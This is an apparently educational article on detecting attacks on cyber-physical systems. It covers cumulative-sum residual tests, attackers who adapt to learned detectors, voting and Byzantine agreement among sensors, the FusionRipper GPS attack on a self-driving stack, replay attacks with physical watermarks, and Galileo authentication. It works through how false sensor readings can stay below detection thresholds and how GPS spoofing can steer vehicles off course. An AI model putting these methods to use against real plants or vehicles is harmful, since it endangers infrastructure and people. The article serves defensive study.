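In the gas tank example, the noise is 0.05 bar, the five-sigma limit is 0.25 bar and the sensor gives one reading a second. For the cumulative sum, δ could be 0.06 bar, just above the average residual of 0.04 bar that noise alone produces, and τ could be 0.5 bar. If the noise is independent and follows the bell curve, these settings give no more false alarms than the five-sigma limit. Over a minute, undetected residuals can total up to 15 bar under the single-reading test and 4.1 bar under the cumulative sum. Both totals keep growing as the attack continues.

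Whether these residuals turn into a real error of the same size depends on how the model makes its predictions. Suppose it predicts each pressure from the last reported one and the valve commands since then. The controller's set point is 10 bar, but the attacker keeps reporting 9.9, so the controller leaves the inlet valve open and the true pressure rises by 0.05 bar a second. The model predicts 9.95 for the next reading, and the attacker reports 9.9 again, so the residual is 0.05, which is less than δ. Because each prediction starts from the false 9.9 instead of the true pressure, the residual stays at 0.05, and the cumulative sum has still not risen after 80 seconds, when the true pressure is 4 bar higher.

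In general, if D is the gap between the true and reported values, a constant residual δ changes it at each step to

D(new) = a × D(old) + δ

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains in the process until the next reading. In a closed tank, gas that has entered stays there, so a is 1 and the gap keeps growing. If the process loses a tenth of any disturbance each second, a is 0.9 and the gap stops growing at δ/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6 bar for the δ used here. Water levels and ships' positions behave like the closed tank, which is why a slow false drift could carry the yacht so far. Processes that return to equilibrium by themselves put a limit on the damage.

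### Judging a detector by undetected damage

Urbina and colleagues evaluate detectors against an assumed attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who does as much damage as possible while always staying below the threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the attacker adjusts the false readings to stay below it.

Engineers usually evaluate a detector by plotting the share of attacks it catches against its false alarm rate, using the same set of attacks at every threshold. Against an attacker who always adapts, the share caught is zero by definition, however good the detector is. Urbina and colleagues therefore replace that share with the worst damage an undetected attack can do per unit of time, such as how fast it can lower the pH of water. They plot this damage against the average time between false alarms. Of two detectors with equally frequent false alarms, the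 better one allows less damage.

Researchers first tried the conventional approach on a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. A pump adds acid to the water, and a controller switches it on and off according to a pH sensor. The researchers compared the sensor's readings with a simple model of the pH and kept a cumulative sum of the differences. This detector caught every attack they launched, including several random ones, so it would have scored perfectly on the conventional measure.

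The next attacks were designed to stay undetected. A pH below 5 would damage the plant's filters and pipes, and against a linear model an attacker could reach that level in less than three minutes. A more detailed nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model prevented it indefinitely. Better models predict more accurately, so a false reading has to stay closer to the truth to avoid an alarm.

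In another stage of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller stops the inflow when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the reported level had to fall 0.3 metres behind the real one. A test on single readings could prevent undetected spills only if its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. Engineers who used a cumulative sum instead could prevent a spill if they accepted one false alarm every 170 minutes.

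That is a useful improvement, but one false alarm every 170 minutes still means eight or nine a day from a single tank. The figure also comes from only eight hours of normal operation, in which a detector at that setting would have raised about three false alarms. That is enough data to rank the two tests, but too little to predict how often operators of a real plant would face alarms.

The cumulative sum also limited damage better than testing each reading separately, as most earlier studies of attack detection had done. This held on data from a large American water utility and in a simulation of grid frequency, except at simulation settings with extremely frequent false alarms. On the utility's data, a model that used a closely related signal to help predict another reduced the possible damage further, assuming the attacker controls only one of the two.

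The grid simulation also compared false readings with false commands. An attacker who falsifies a sensor knows exactly what the detector will receive, while one who falsifies a command to a generator has to guess how the grid will respond, because customers are changing their demand at the same time. A controller that keeps correcting until the measured frequency returns to normal can eventually cancel the effect of false commands, since its readings are genuine, but it gave no such protection against false readings.

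Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker more capable than most real ones, so their results are upper limits on the damage possible with a given set of compromised devices. If the attacker controls every sensor and actuator, the damage has no such limit, because the sensors can report exactly what the model predicts while the equipment does something else, as in Stuxnet's valve attack.

### Learned detectors and attacks that adapt to them

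A detection rate measured on random faults does not measure how well a test detects readings chosen by someone who knows the test. An attacker needs only one harmful set of readings that passes, and a test that catches 99.9 percent of random faults may let through many such sets or none.

The same problem affects machine-learning detectors, which learn from past data what normal readings look like. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on such detectors and concludes that strong results on clean data are not evidence of robustness against an adversary.

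*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes two of those attacks. Zizzo and colleagues studied a neural network that monitored 12 sensors in a water treatment system, and they could hide an attack by altering about three sensors on average. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95 percent of the monitored signals, presumably because old readings conflict with live ones. Readings crafted to respect the relationships between sensors needed less access. Attacks developed without knowledge of the detector also worked against three different types of neural network, so replacing one type with another offers little defence.

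Knowing more about the detector still helps the attacker. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained a program to disturb the timing of a liquid-mixing process while evading neural-network detectors. The detection rate fell by 17 to 28 percent when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors, by 29 to 69 percent with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95 percent with full knowledge. Because these attacks changed the process's timing instead of its reported values, the results are better evidence about the detectors than about false sensor data.

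Islam and colleagues tested their attacks on power grids against ten learned detectors. The attacks were not designed for any particular detector, but evaded them 84 percent of the time on average. The researchers also measured how much the attacks distorted the control centre's estimate of demand, which matters because an attack that passes every test poses little threat if it barely changes the estimate. They note that most earlier studies reported only evasion or estimation errors.

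*Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a neural network on attack-free data and the laws of power flow to estimate the state of a grid. It then tests the network with stealthy attacks built with knowledge of the grid and measures how far the estimates are from the true state. Like Urbina and colleagues' measure, this counts the error that an attack causes, whether or not anyone detects it.

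Attacks generated by neural networks can have a weakness, too little noise, but existing detectors can still miss them. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) tested three methods that replace a grid's readings with artificial ones learned from past data. The usual residual test caught at most 5 percent of these attacks, about the same as its false alarm rate. Learned detectors that had scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on older false data injection attacks did far worse on the new ones, and one neural network caught none of them.

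But the artificial readings fitted the grid model too well. A network trained to minimize its average error reproduces the predictable part of a reading and leaves out most of the random noise. The typical residual statistic, based on squared errors, was 4 to 44 times smaller than normal. The usual test flags only residuals that are too large. Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit and caught 89 to 99 percent of the attacks, with false alarms on about 4 percent of normal readings. Detection fell as low as 70 percent in trials where the meters' noise did not follow the usual assumptions.

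This improvement takes little extra computation, since the control centre already calculates the residual. But Liu, Wu and Liu explicitly leave out attackers who adapt to the new test, so their detection rates apply only to attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The lower limit also doesn't detect the original 2009 attack, which adds Hc to genuine readings and keeps their noise, so the residual is neither too large nor too small.

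## Why voting among sensors fails when one attacker reaches several

Duplicate sensors are the usual protection against a sensor that might break. Suppose the gas tank has three pressure sensors, each wrong with probability p = 0.001, and the controller uses the middle reading. The result can be wrong only if at least two sensors are wrong at once. If their faults are independent, the chance of that is

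3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million, more than 300 times rarer than a fault in a single sensor. Even this overstates the risk, because two sensors that err in opposite directions leave the correct reading in the middle.

The calculation does not apply to an attacker who can reach two of the three sensors and falsify both at any time. If the true pressure is 14 bar and the attacker sets two readings to 10 bar, the middle value is 10 bar. An attacker who controls only one sensor can achieve very little, because the middle value stays between the two genuine readings. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to reach a second sensor after the first.

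### When several sensors count as one

Accidents can also defeat a vote through common-mode failure. If 1 percent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, the chance of losing the vote that way is 0.00001, more than three times the chance from independent faults. According to guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2024), every copy of a redundant system can contain the same design defect, which stays hidden until an unusual event triggers it. An attacker who knows about the defect can cause that event deliberately.

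| What the sensors share | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| A network | A failed switch cuts off every reading | An intruder rewrites every reading |
| A controller | A broken input card loses the signals | Malicious code replaces every input, as Stuxnet did |
| An antenna | A loose cable silences every receiver | A forged signal misleads every receiver |
| A supplier | Every unit has the same design defect | The same flaw or tampered update works on every unit |

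Most of these accidents are easy to notice because readings disappear, while the attacks leave believable readings in place.

Sensors can also share a weakness through the equipment engineers use to maintain them. The safety consultancy exida's *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattack* identifies shared engineering workstations and laptops as a way an intruder could reach both control and safety functions. NRC's *Item C-13* lists another case, using the same sensors for control and protection. If the tank's controller and its emergency shutdown both rely on one pressure sensor, a single false reading defeats both.

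The security of a vote among sensors depends on how many separate things an attacker must control to win it. Against an attacker, five sensors are no safer than three if three of the five share a network, because one break-in then gives the attacker a majority.

### Agreement among controllers

Plants often duplicate controllers as well as sensors, and the controllers must work from the same readings. A compromised sensor can prevent this by sending 14 bar to one controller and 10 bar to another. Connecting both controllers to the same wire doesn't fully solve the problem, because one may read a borderline electrical signal as a 0 and the other as a 1.

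Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe this as a problem of generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. They prove that when messages are unsigned, n participants can tolerate m traitors only if

n > 3m

There must be more than three times as many participants as traitors, so tolerating one traitor requires at least four participants, and tolerating two requires at least seven.

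Three components are too few to tolerate one that is compromised. Suppose a sensor sends pressure readings to two controllers, A and B. A receives 14 from the sensor, but B reports having received 10. Either B is compromised or the sensor sent them different values, and A receives the same messages in both cases. To be safe against a compromised B, A must use 14. By the same reasoning, B must use 10 if that is what the sensor sent it. If the sensor is the compromised component, the two uncompromised controllers are then acting on different pressures.

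A third controller, C, solves this. Each controller passes the value it received to the other two, then takes the middle of the three values. If the sensor sends the controllers 10, 12 and 14, all three end up with the same list and use 12. If the sensor correctly sends 14 to everyone but C is compromised, A and B each have two 14s and whatever C sent, so both use 14.

The method needs 9 messages for one traitor among four participants, but 156 for two among seven. Accepting approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of participants required. Unforgeable signatures reduce it, because A and B can then show each other what the sensor signed. Two different signed values prove that the sensor is at fault, and agreement becomes possible with any number of traitors.

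Controllers can agree on a false reading. A sensor that sends the same false value to every controller passes this procedure, whether or not the messages are signed, so Lamport and colleagues recommend several input devices for important data. A different limit applies when many sensors report to a single computer, because there are no other controllers to reach agreement with. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites a proof that such a system can keep its detection errors very rare only if fewer than half of the sensors are compromised.

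### Recovering the true state when some sensors are false

Fewer than half is also the best possible result for a control system, and many systems fall well short of it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, work out exactly how many false sensors a given system can tolerate. They describe the system by two equations:

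x(t + 1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x is the true state, A describes how it changes from one reading to the next, C describes what each sensor measures, and y is the list of reported readings. The attacker's errors e are zero for genuine sensors and can be any size for false ones.

Let z be the difference between two possible states. The computer can recover the true state despite any q false sensors if, and only if, every such difference would eventually show on more than 2q sensors. Over N readings, the condition is

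|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(N−1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

where supp means the set of sensors with a nonzero entry, ∪ combines the sets, and the vertical bars count the sensors in the result.

The factor of two comes from the possibility of a tie. Suppose two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors, and the attacker makes half of those sensors report the wrong state. Then q sensors support one state, q support the other, and all the rest fit both.

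A ship's state might consist of its position along a channel and its speed. If the ship has three position sensors, a difference in position shows on all three at once, and a difference in speed shows on all three by the next reading. Since 3 is more than 2 × 1, the ship can tolerate one false sensor. If it instead has one position sensor and four speed sensors, two positions a kilometre apart at the same speed give different readings only on the position sensor. The ship therefore cannot tolerate a false reading from its position sensor, even though it has five sensors in total.

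*Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, that the state can still be determined after removing any 2q sensors. Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it. According to *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025), detection requires only that the state can still be determined after removing any q sensors. Similarly, in the gas tank, two sensors are enough to detect a disagreement, but a third is needed to tell which one is wrong.

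The condition also applies to false data injection in the 300-bus grid, where an attacker could change part of the estimate undetectably by altering four of the 1,122 meters. A difference that shows on only four meters satisfies the condition for q = 1 but not for q = 2. The control centre can therefore be sure of correcting at most one false meter, even though 560 would still be fewer than half. If two of those four meters were false, it could detect a conflict but might not be able to tell which pair was correct.

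Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all combinations of A and C reach the maximum of just under half the sensors. That result covers matrices with arbitrary entries, but the matrices of real systems contain many zeros because most sensors measure only one part of the process.

Their guarantee assumes an exact model, no noise and the same set of false sensors throughout. Finding the false sensors can also be slow. The best method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings, and with 40 sensors there are about a trillion possible sets. A faster method chooses the state that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies between predicted and actual readings. When several identical sensors measure one quantity, this gives the middle reading. But it can fail where the full search succeeds. For example, if one sensor responds three times as strongly as each of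 two others, a false reading from it outweighs the other two combined.

Later work extends the guarantee to noisy systems. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the condition to safety monitors for machine-learning controllers in mobile networks, and warns that a safety guarantee can fail abruptly even if the estimate it depends on gets worse gradually.

### FusionRipper and the filter that favoured GPS

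A vote counts every sensor equally, but most vehicles use sensor fusion, which gives more weight to the sensors that seem most accurate at the time. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that an attacker could exploit this by falsifying GPS alone. Their attack, FusionRipper, targeted the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which combined GPS with inertial sensors and lidar, a sensor that scans the surroundings with laser pulses. The software compared the lidar scans with a detailed map.

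Apollo's Kalman filter predicts the car's position from the inertial data, then corrects the prediction with each GPS or lidar position. For a single coordinate, the calculation is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is that of the measurement's error. For example, if P and R are both 0.01 square metres, the filter moves its estimate halfway to the measurement. If P rises to 0.04, it moves 80 percent of the way to a GPS position with the same R. A lidar position with an R of 0.16 would move it only 20 percent.

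The combination usually resisted false GPS. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging sequence of false positions in each ten-second window of a recorded drive. In 76 percent of the windows, even that sequence could not shift the estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to move a car off a local road. An outlier test rejected large errors, and lidar supplied five corrections between GPS readings. With artificial noise-free data, the largest shift was less than 8 centimetres.

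But in 14 percent of the windows the shift exceeded 2 metres. This tended to happen when ordinary sensor noise and inaccuracies in matching the lidar scans to the map made both P and the lidar's R high, which gave GPS the most weight. The false GPS then pulled the estimate so far from the true position that the genuine lidar positions failed the outlier test. The filter discarded them, and the error grew exponentially.

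An attacker in a following car cannot see the filter's confidence but can watch how the victim's car moves. FusionRipper first applies a constant false offset and waits until the car drifts noticeably within its lane, which suggests that GPS has gained influence. It then increases the offset rapidly. The car steers opposite to the offset to correct an error that does not exist, as the yacht's crew did.

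On Apollo's own recording, with up to two minutes for each attempt, both stages were necessary:

| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Across six recordings, FusionRipper succeeded in at least 97 percent of attempts to send the car off the road and about 91 percent of attempts to send it into the oncoming lane. The attack took less than 30 seconds on average.

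These rates use the settings that worked best on each recording, which a real attacker would not know beforehand. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings from other recordings, the average success rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 percent. They also ran the complete Apollo software in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another, but did not test a real car on a road. Apollo was the only production-grade system they could obtain, so the result may not apply to other companies' cars.

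### Making different sensors agree on something false

Other attacks also depend on which sensor has the most influence. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how each attack leads to a driving error. Several attacks that use false lidar signals, including one that hides real objects, lead to a collision only if lidar dominates sensor fusion.

An attacker can instead falsify the data from several kinds of sensor consistently. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that deceived both camera and lidar, and a later study in which one object targeted camera, lidar and radar together. It also describes a timing attack in which delaying the lidar data by one frame reduced a standard measure of 3D object detection by 88.5 percent, although the data were genuine.

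In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated a false car or pedestrian at the same place in camera and lidar data. The detection software accepted it in 342 of 400 street scenes (85.5 percent). They inserted the false object directly into the data, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could align the two signals on a moving car. The success rate alone also does not show how much the matching camera image contributed, since the software might have accepted the false lidar points without it.

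Comparing positions among several vehicles has a similar weakness. In some drone swarms, each drone measures its distance to the others by radio and checks whether the GPS positions fit. If an attacker shifts every position by the same amount b, the differences between them do not change:

(position 1 + b) − (position 2 + b) = position 1 − position 2

Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested one such check in simulation. It flagged only 1.7 percent of these attacks, less than its 5 percent false alarm rate. The attack is harder to carry out than ordinary spoofing, which makes every receiver report the same place and so contradicts the measured distances. Park and Yoo cite a proof that one transmitter can preserve the exact formation of up to nine drones. For larger swarms, they assume an attacker who can do the same.

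A position reference independent of GPS, such as a camera that recognizes landmarks, makes the shift detectable. But if the reference can drift, a slow attack can go undetected because it looks like drift. In one set of simulations, the slowest detectable attack shifted the position at about 2.7 times the reference's drift rate plus 1.3 centimetres per second. The references also have to fail independently. A 10 percent rate of simultaneous failure cut detection from 100 to 17 percent.

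### What redundancy still buys

Redundancy makes an attack harder by increasing the number and variety of things an attacker must control, but it helps much less than calculations for random faults suggest. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in any make of sensor, then three sensors of the same make leave a 10 percent chance of winning the vote, because one flaw compromises all three. With three different makes, the attacker needs flaws in at least two, and the chance falls to 2.8 percent if the flaws are independent. That is less than a fourfold improvement, compared with more than 300-fold against independent accidents. The improvement would probably be even smaller against a skilled attacker, since someone who can find one flaw is more likely to find another.

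Using sensors that work on different physical principles can help more than using sensors of different makes. A laser that falsifies lidar data does not affect an inertial sensor, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports over 90 percent accuracy in detecting errors caused by lidar spoofing by comparing the two. A camera could help against FusionRipper by checking the car's position between the lane markings. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) estimates that a defence limited to roads with markings could still cover 99.2 percent of such attempts, because the attacker cannot choose where the filter becomes vulnerable.

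If the gas tank shuts down whenever any one of its three sensors reports a dangerous pressure, an attacker must falsify all three, instead of two, to hide the danger. But an attacker who controls just one sensor can then stop the plant at will. Accidental shutdowns also become more likely. If each sensor falsely reports danger with probability 0.001, the chance of an accidental shutdown is roughly three in a thousand, about a thousand times higher than with a vote. Similarly, Shen and colleagues point out that even a self-driving car that detects every attack may no longer know where it is, and could have to stop in the middle of a motorway.

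## Hidden test signals, authentication and independent measurements

Voting and consistency checks fail when an attacker can supply every reading they compare. Other defences depend on something the attacker lacks: knowledge of a random signal hidden in the commands, a cryptographic key, or access to a separate instrument.

### Why a recording passes the residual test

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed replay attacks mathematically in 2009. Their attacker must control the plant's sensors and have some way to disturb the plant, but doesn't need a model of it. In his abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares the method to recording security videos and playing them back during a break-in.

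The detector's model knows the plant only through its readings and commands. When a replay starts, the model's prediction may differ from the one it made at the same point in the original recording. If d is that difference, each new reading changes it to

d(new) = M × d(old), where M = (A + BL)(I − KC)

Here A describes how the plant's state changes by itself, B how commands change it, and C what the sensors measure. L is the controller's response to the estimated state, and K determines how far the filter corrects its estimate after each reading. I is the identity matrix, or 1 when there is only one quantity.

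In the gas tank, A, B and C can all be 1. Suppose the controller cancels half of any pressure deviation each second, so L is −0.5, and the filter moves its estimate 60 percent of the way to each new reading, so K is 0.6. M is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A difference of 0.2 bar at the start of the replay shrinks to 0.04 bar after one second and 0.008 bar after two. From then on, the residuals are almost identical to those during the recording.

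*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proves the general result by treating the recording as the output of a second plant running at a different time. Once the predictions match, the chi-squared test raises alarms only as often during the attack as it does in normal operation.

Mo and Sinopoli's stability condition requires M to shrink every such difference over time. If M makes differences grow, the residuals soon become so large that the test detects any long replay, according to *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021). Differences grow when a controller needs live feedback to keep its own calculations from diverging. Engineers usually avoid such controllers because an ordinary sensor failure could also make those calculations diverge.

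### A signal that the recording cannot contain

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is the physical watermark, a small random signal added to every command. With it, the tank's inlet valve lets in slightly more or less gas than the controller calculated. The model includes the watermark in its predictions, so the residuals stay the same in normal operation.

A recording contains the plant's response to the watermark at the time of recording, but the model predicts the response to the current one. For the tank,

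residual during replay = recorded residual + e₀ + 0.2e₁ + 0.04e₂ + …

where e₀ is the latest difference between the old watermark and the current one, e₁ is the difference a second earlier, and so on. An attacker cannot record the right response in advance because the controller has not yet chosen the watermark. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, compare this to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends to another and expects back as proof that the reply is fresh.

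If the watermark changes the pressure by a random amount with standard deviation s each second, the average of z = (residual/σ)² rises during a replay from 1 to

1 + 2s² / ((1 − M²)σ²)

The factor of two appears because the old and current watermarks both add to the spread. One residual gives little evidence, so the detector averages z over a longer period. The table is based on the tank's residual spread of 0.05 bar and assumed natural pressure disturbances of 0.03 bar a second.

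| Watermark, s | Average z during replay | Averaging period | Increase in mean squared pressure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No period is long enough | 0 |
| 0.015 bar | 1.19 | 12 minutes | 17% |
| 0.03 bar | 1.75 | 100 seconds | 67% |
| 0.06 bar | 4 | 20 seconds | 267% |

With each watermark, the threshold allows one false alarm every five or six hours, and the test catches about 93 percent of replays in one full averaging period. A larger watermark detects replays faster, but the extra pressure error grows with the square of the watermark's size. It also makes the valve move more, which adds wear.

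Control engineers usually measure this loss with a cost that combines squared deviations from the set point with squared control effort. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, show how to maximize the probability of detection for a given loss of performance. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. A watermark that increased the control cost by 30 percent made the chi-squared statistic rise during a replay. They also tested increases from 10 to 100 percent, so the loss of performance could be large even at a plant that is never attacked.

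A detector can also check whether the residuals are correlated with the watermark. During a replay, the model subtracts a predicted response to the watermark that the readings do not contain, which creates this correlation. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) derives the correlation and shows that it generally grows with the watermark's variance.

Checking for the watermark can help distinguish attacks from accidents. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) simulated a sensor fault that triggered the chi-squared test but not a correlation test, because the faulty readings still contained the watermark. A frozen sensor would lose the watermark just as a replay does, so a missing watermark does not prove an attack.

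Later designs try to reduce the watermark's drawbacks by varying it. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a program to keep the watermark small in normal operation and strengthen it when the detector's output suggests an attack. They tested it on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller and on a physical stepper motor. *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that watermarking quickly detected replayed measurements on a one-tenth-scale self-driving rover.

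*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a simulated robot arm that steers by camera. A neural network predicts how a compressed version of the image should change after each watermarked command. The robot has to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm, so a random signal in its commands could be dangerous. The researchers therefore trained the program that chooses the watermark with a penalty for violating the safe distance from the human arm.

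These tests used simulations and small laboratory hardware. They show that the principle works on real machines, but not how many false alarms or how much wear a watermark would cause over years in a full-size plant.

### Attackers who can read the commands

A watermark is no longer secret if the attacker can read the commands. An attacker who also knows how the plant responds can calculate the watermark's effect and add it to the false readings. In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) prove that the chi-squared test cannot detect an attacker who estimates the watermark exactly.

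They also simulated an attacker who starts without a model and learns one by observing commands and readings. In 500 simulations of a simplified chemical plant, the detector's alarm was on for a median of more than 90 percent of the time during a plain replay attack, but only about 20 percent during an attack by someone who had learned the model.

Rubio-Hernán and colleagues propose switching the watermark among several probability distributions so that the attacker has less time to learn each one. This improved detection, and switching every 7 readings worked better than switching every 20. But switching only makes learning harder, so an attacker who already knows the model and can read each command before forging the next reading can still calculate the response to any watermark.

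A watermark check can also fail if it runs on a device the attackers control. Stuxnet's code handled both the readings and the commands inside the controller, so the attackers could have tampered with a check running there. A separate computer that knew the watermark could have exposed the 21-second recording, though attackers who expected such a check might have calculated fake readings that responded correctly to the watermark.

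Watermarks do not detect false data injection, in which an attacker adds errors to live readings. These readings still contain the correct response to the watermark, so they pass the test, which checks only whether readings are fresh.

Weerakkody and colleagues propose a "moving target" defense against attackers who know the model and can read every command and sensor. Engineers add equipment whose behaviour depends on the main process and changes in a secret random sequence, along with sensors to measure it. To hide an attack, the attacker must also forge the readings from these added sensors. In a simulation with four extra state variables and two extra sensors, an attacker who knew only the sequence's probability distribution was easy to detect, but one who knew the sequence itself could greatly alter the water levels undetected. The defense therefore requires protecting the sequence as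 well as installing extra physical equipment.

### Galileo's delayed keys

Satellite navigation needs a different kind of secret from the shared key that a sensor and a controller use for authentication codes, because a satellite broadcasts to everyone. If every receiver held the key, anyone could extract it from one receiver and forge messages to the rest.

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) avoids this problem by releasing its keys late. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data, which include its orbit and clock corrections. In the next half-minute block, it sends a short authentication code calculated from those data with a key that is still secret. It releases the key in the block after that. The receiver then recalculates the code and checks that it matches.

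Once the key is public, anyone can use it to forge a code, so receivers accept only codes that arrived before the key's release. To check this, a receiver needs a roughly accurate clock that does not depend on the signal under test. If it gets its time only from the satellites, an attacker who sets its clock back can forge codes with keys that are already public.

The receiver also has to know that the key came from Galileo. The operators generate a long chain of keys in advance, each calculated from the one before with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and release the keys in reverse order. A receiver can apply the function to a new key and check that the result is the previously released key, but nobody can calculate the next key from those already released. A conventional digital signature authenticates only the first key released, because such signatures are too long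 to attach to every message on the slow navigation channel.

Galileo satellites began transmitting OSNMA in test mode in 2021, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA*. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, describes it in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* as the first GNSS authentication service openly available to users around the world. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), many receivers need only a software update to use it.

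Inside GNSS reports that by early 2026, the focus had moved from building Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, to getting manufacturers and operators to use it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* announces plans to authenticate more Galileo data and the navigation data that GPS satellites broadcast. Until GPS data is authenticated, a receiver that combines the two systems uses authenticated data from Galileo and unauthenticated data from GPS. An attacker could jam Galileo and forge GPS, so the receiver needs a rule for what to do when the authenticated signal disappears.

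### Genuine messages at the wrong time

OSNMA authenticates the navigation data but not the arrival times from which a receiver calculates its position, so, like encryption, it does not stop an attacker from rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay.

A delay of 10 microseconds adds 3 kilometres to a measured distance. OSNMA's timing check cannot detect this delay because it only establishes that a code arrived before a key released many seconds later. An attacker whose equipment can separate the signals and delay each one differently can also influence which false position the receiver calculates.

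OSNMA still makes forgery much harder, because an attacker must obtain the real navigation data in near real time instead of inventing it. It would expose transmitters that broadcast blank or invalid data, as those in Syria did in 2018. IALA, an international body for marine navigation aids, notes that OSNMA makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it or protect against jamming.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service goes further by protecting the ranging code, the pattern that receivers use to measure a signal's delay. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, Galileo will encrypt this code on one of its signals. A receiver downloads encrypted pieces of the code beforehand and stores a sample of the incoming signal. When OSNMA releases the matching key, the receiver can decrypt the pieces and compare them with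 the sample to measure the signal's delay. It does not have to store a permanent secret that someone could steal.

Engineers began tests on some satellites on 3 December 2025 and planned to cover the whole constellation in 2026. The encrypted pattern stops an attacker from generating a convincing signal in advance. A rebroadcast copy of the signal would still contain the right pattern, so the receiver also needs a good clock or another position source to detect the delay.

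### A valid signature on a false reading

An authentication code shows which device sent a reading, but it doesn't show that the reading is true. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of an attacker who heats the area around a temperature sensor. The sensor correctly measures the raised temperature, and its message passes every cryptographic check.

A sensor with a falsified calibration will still sign its wrong readings. The signature can make operators more likely to believe them, because they may take "authenticated" to mean "correct".

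Authentication is still worth having because an attacker with access to the cable must also reach the sensor or its key. But many industrial protocols lack it. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a version of DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water networks, could authenticate messages. They wrote that PROFIsafe, a safety extension for another common protocol, protected against transmission errors but not deliberate attacks. They also noted that AGA-12, a standard for encrypting industrial communications, had a high deployment cost. Each device needs a key, and someone has to replace it when the device breaks or an employee who had access leaves.

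### Checking where the signal comes from

A receiver can measure the direction a satellite signal comes from, which the signal's contents do not reveal. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a single spoofer transmits every forged signal from one place. Mark Psiaki, then at Cornell University, built a detector that uses this difference and tested it in June 2014 on the White Rose of Drachs, the yacht that the Texas team had steered off course a year earlier.

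The detector uses interferometry, which compares the same radio wave at different antennas. With two antennas a distance L apart, a wave that arrives at angle θ to the line between them travels an extra distance L × cos θ to reach the farther one. The resulting phase difference, in degrees, is

phase difference = 360 × L × cos θ / λ

where λ is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal. The table shows three satellites and antennas 9 centimetres apart, with a spoofer at an angle of 60 degrees.

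| Satellite's angle | Phase difference of genuine signal | Phase difference of forged signal |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 147° | 85° |
| 60° | 85° | 85° |
| 90° | 0° | 85° |

The spoofer can set the timing and contents of each signal, but it cannot make the signals arrive from different directions using a single transmitter. RAIM cannot detect that the signals share a direction because it compares only the measured distances.

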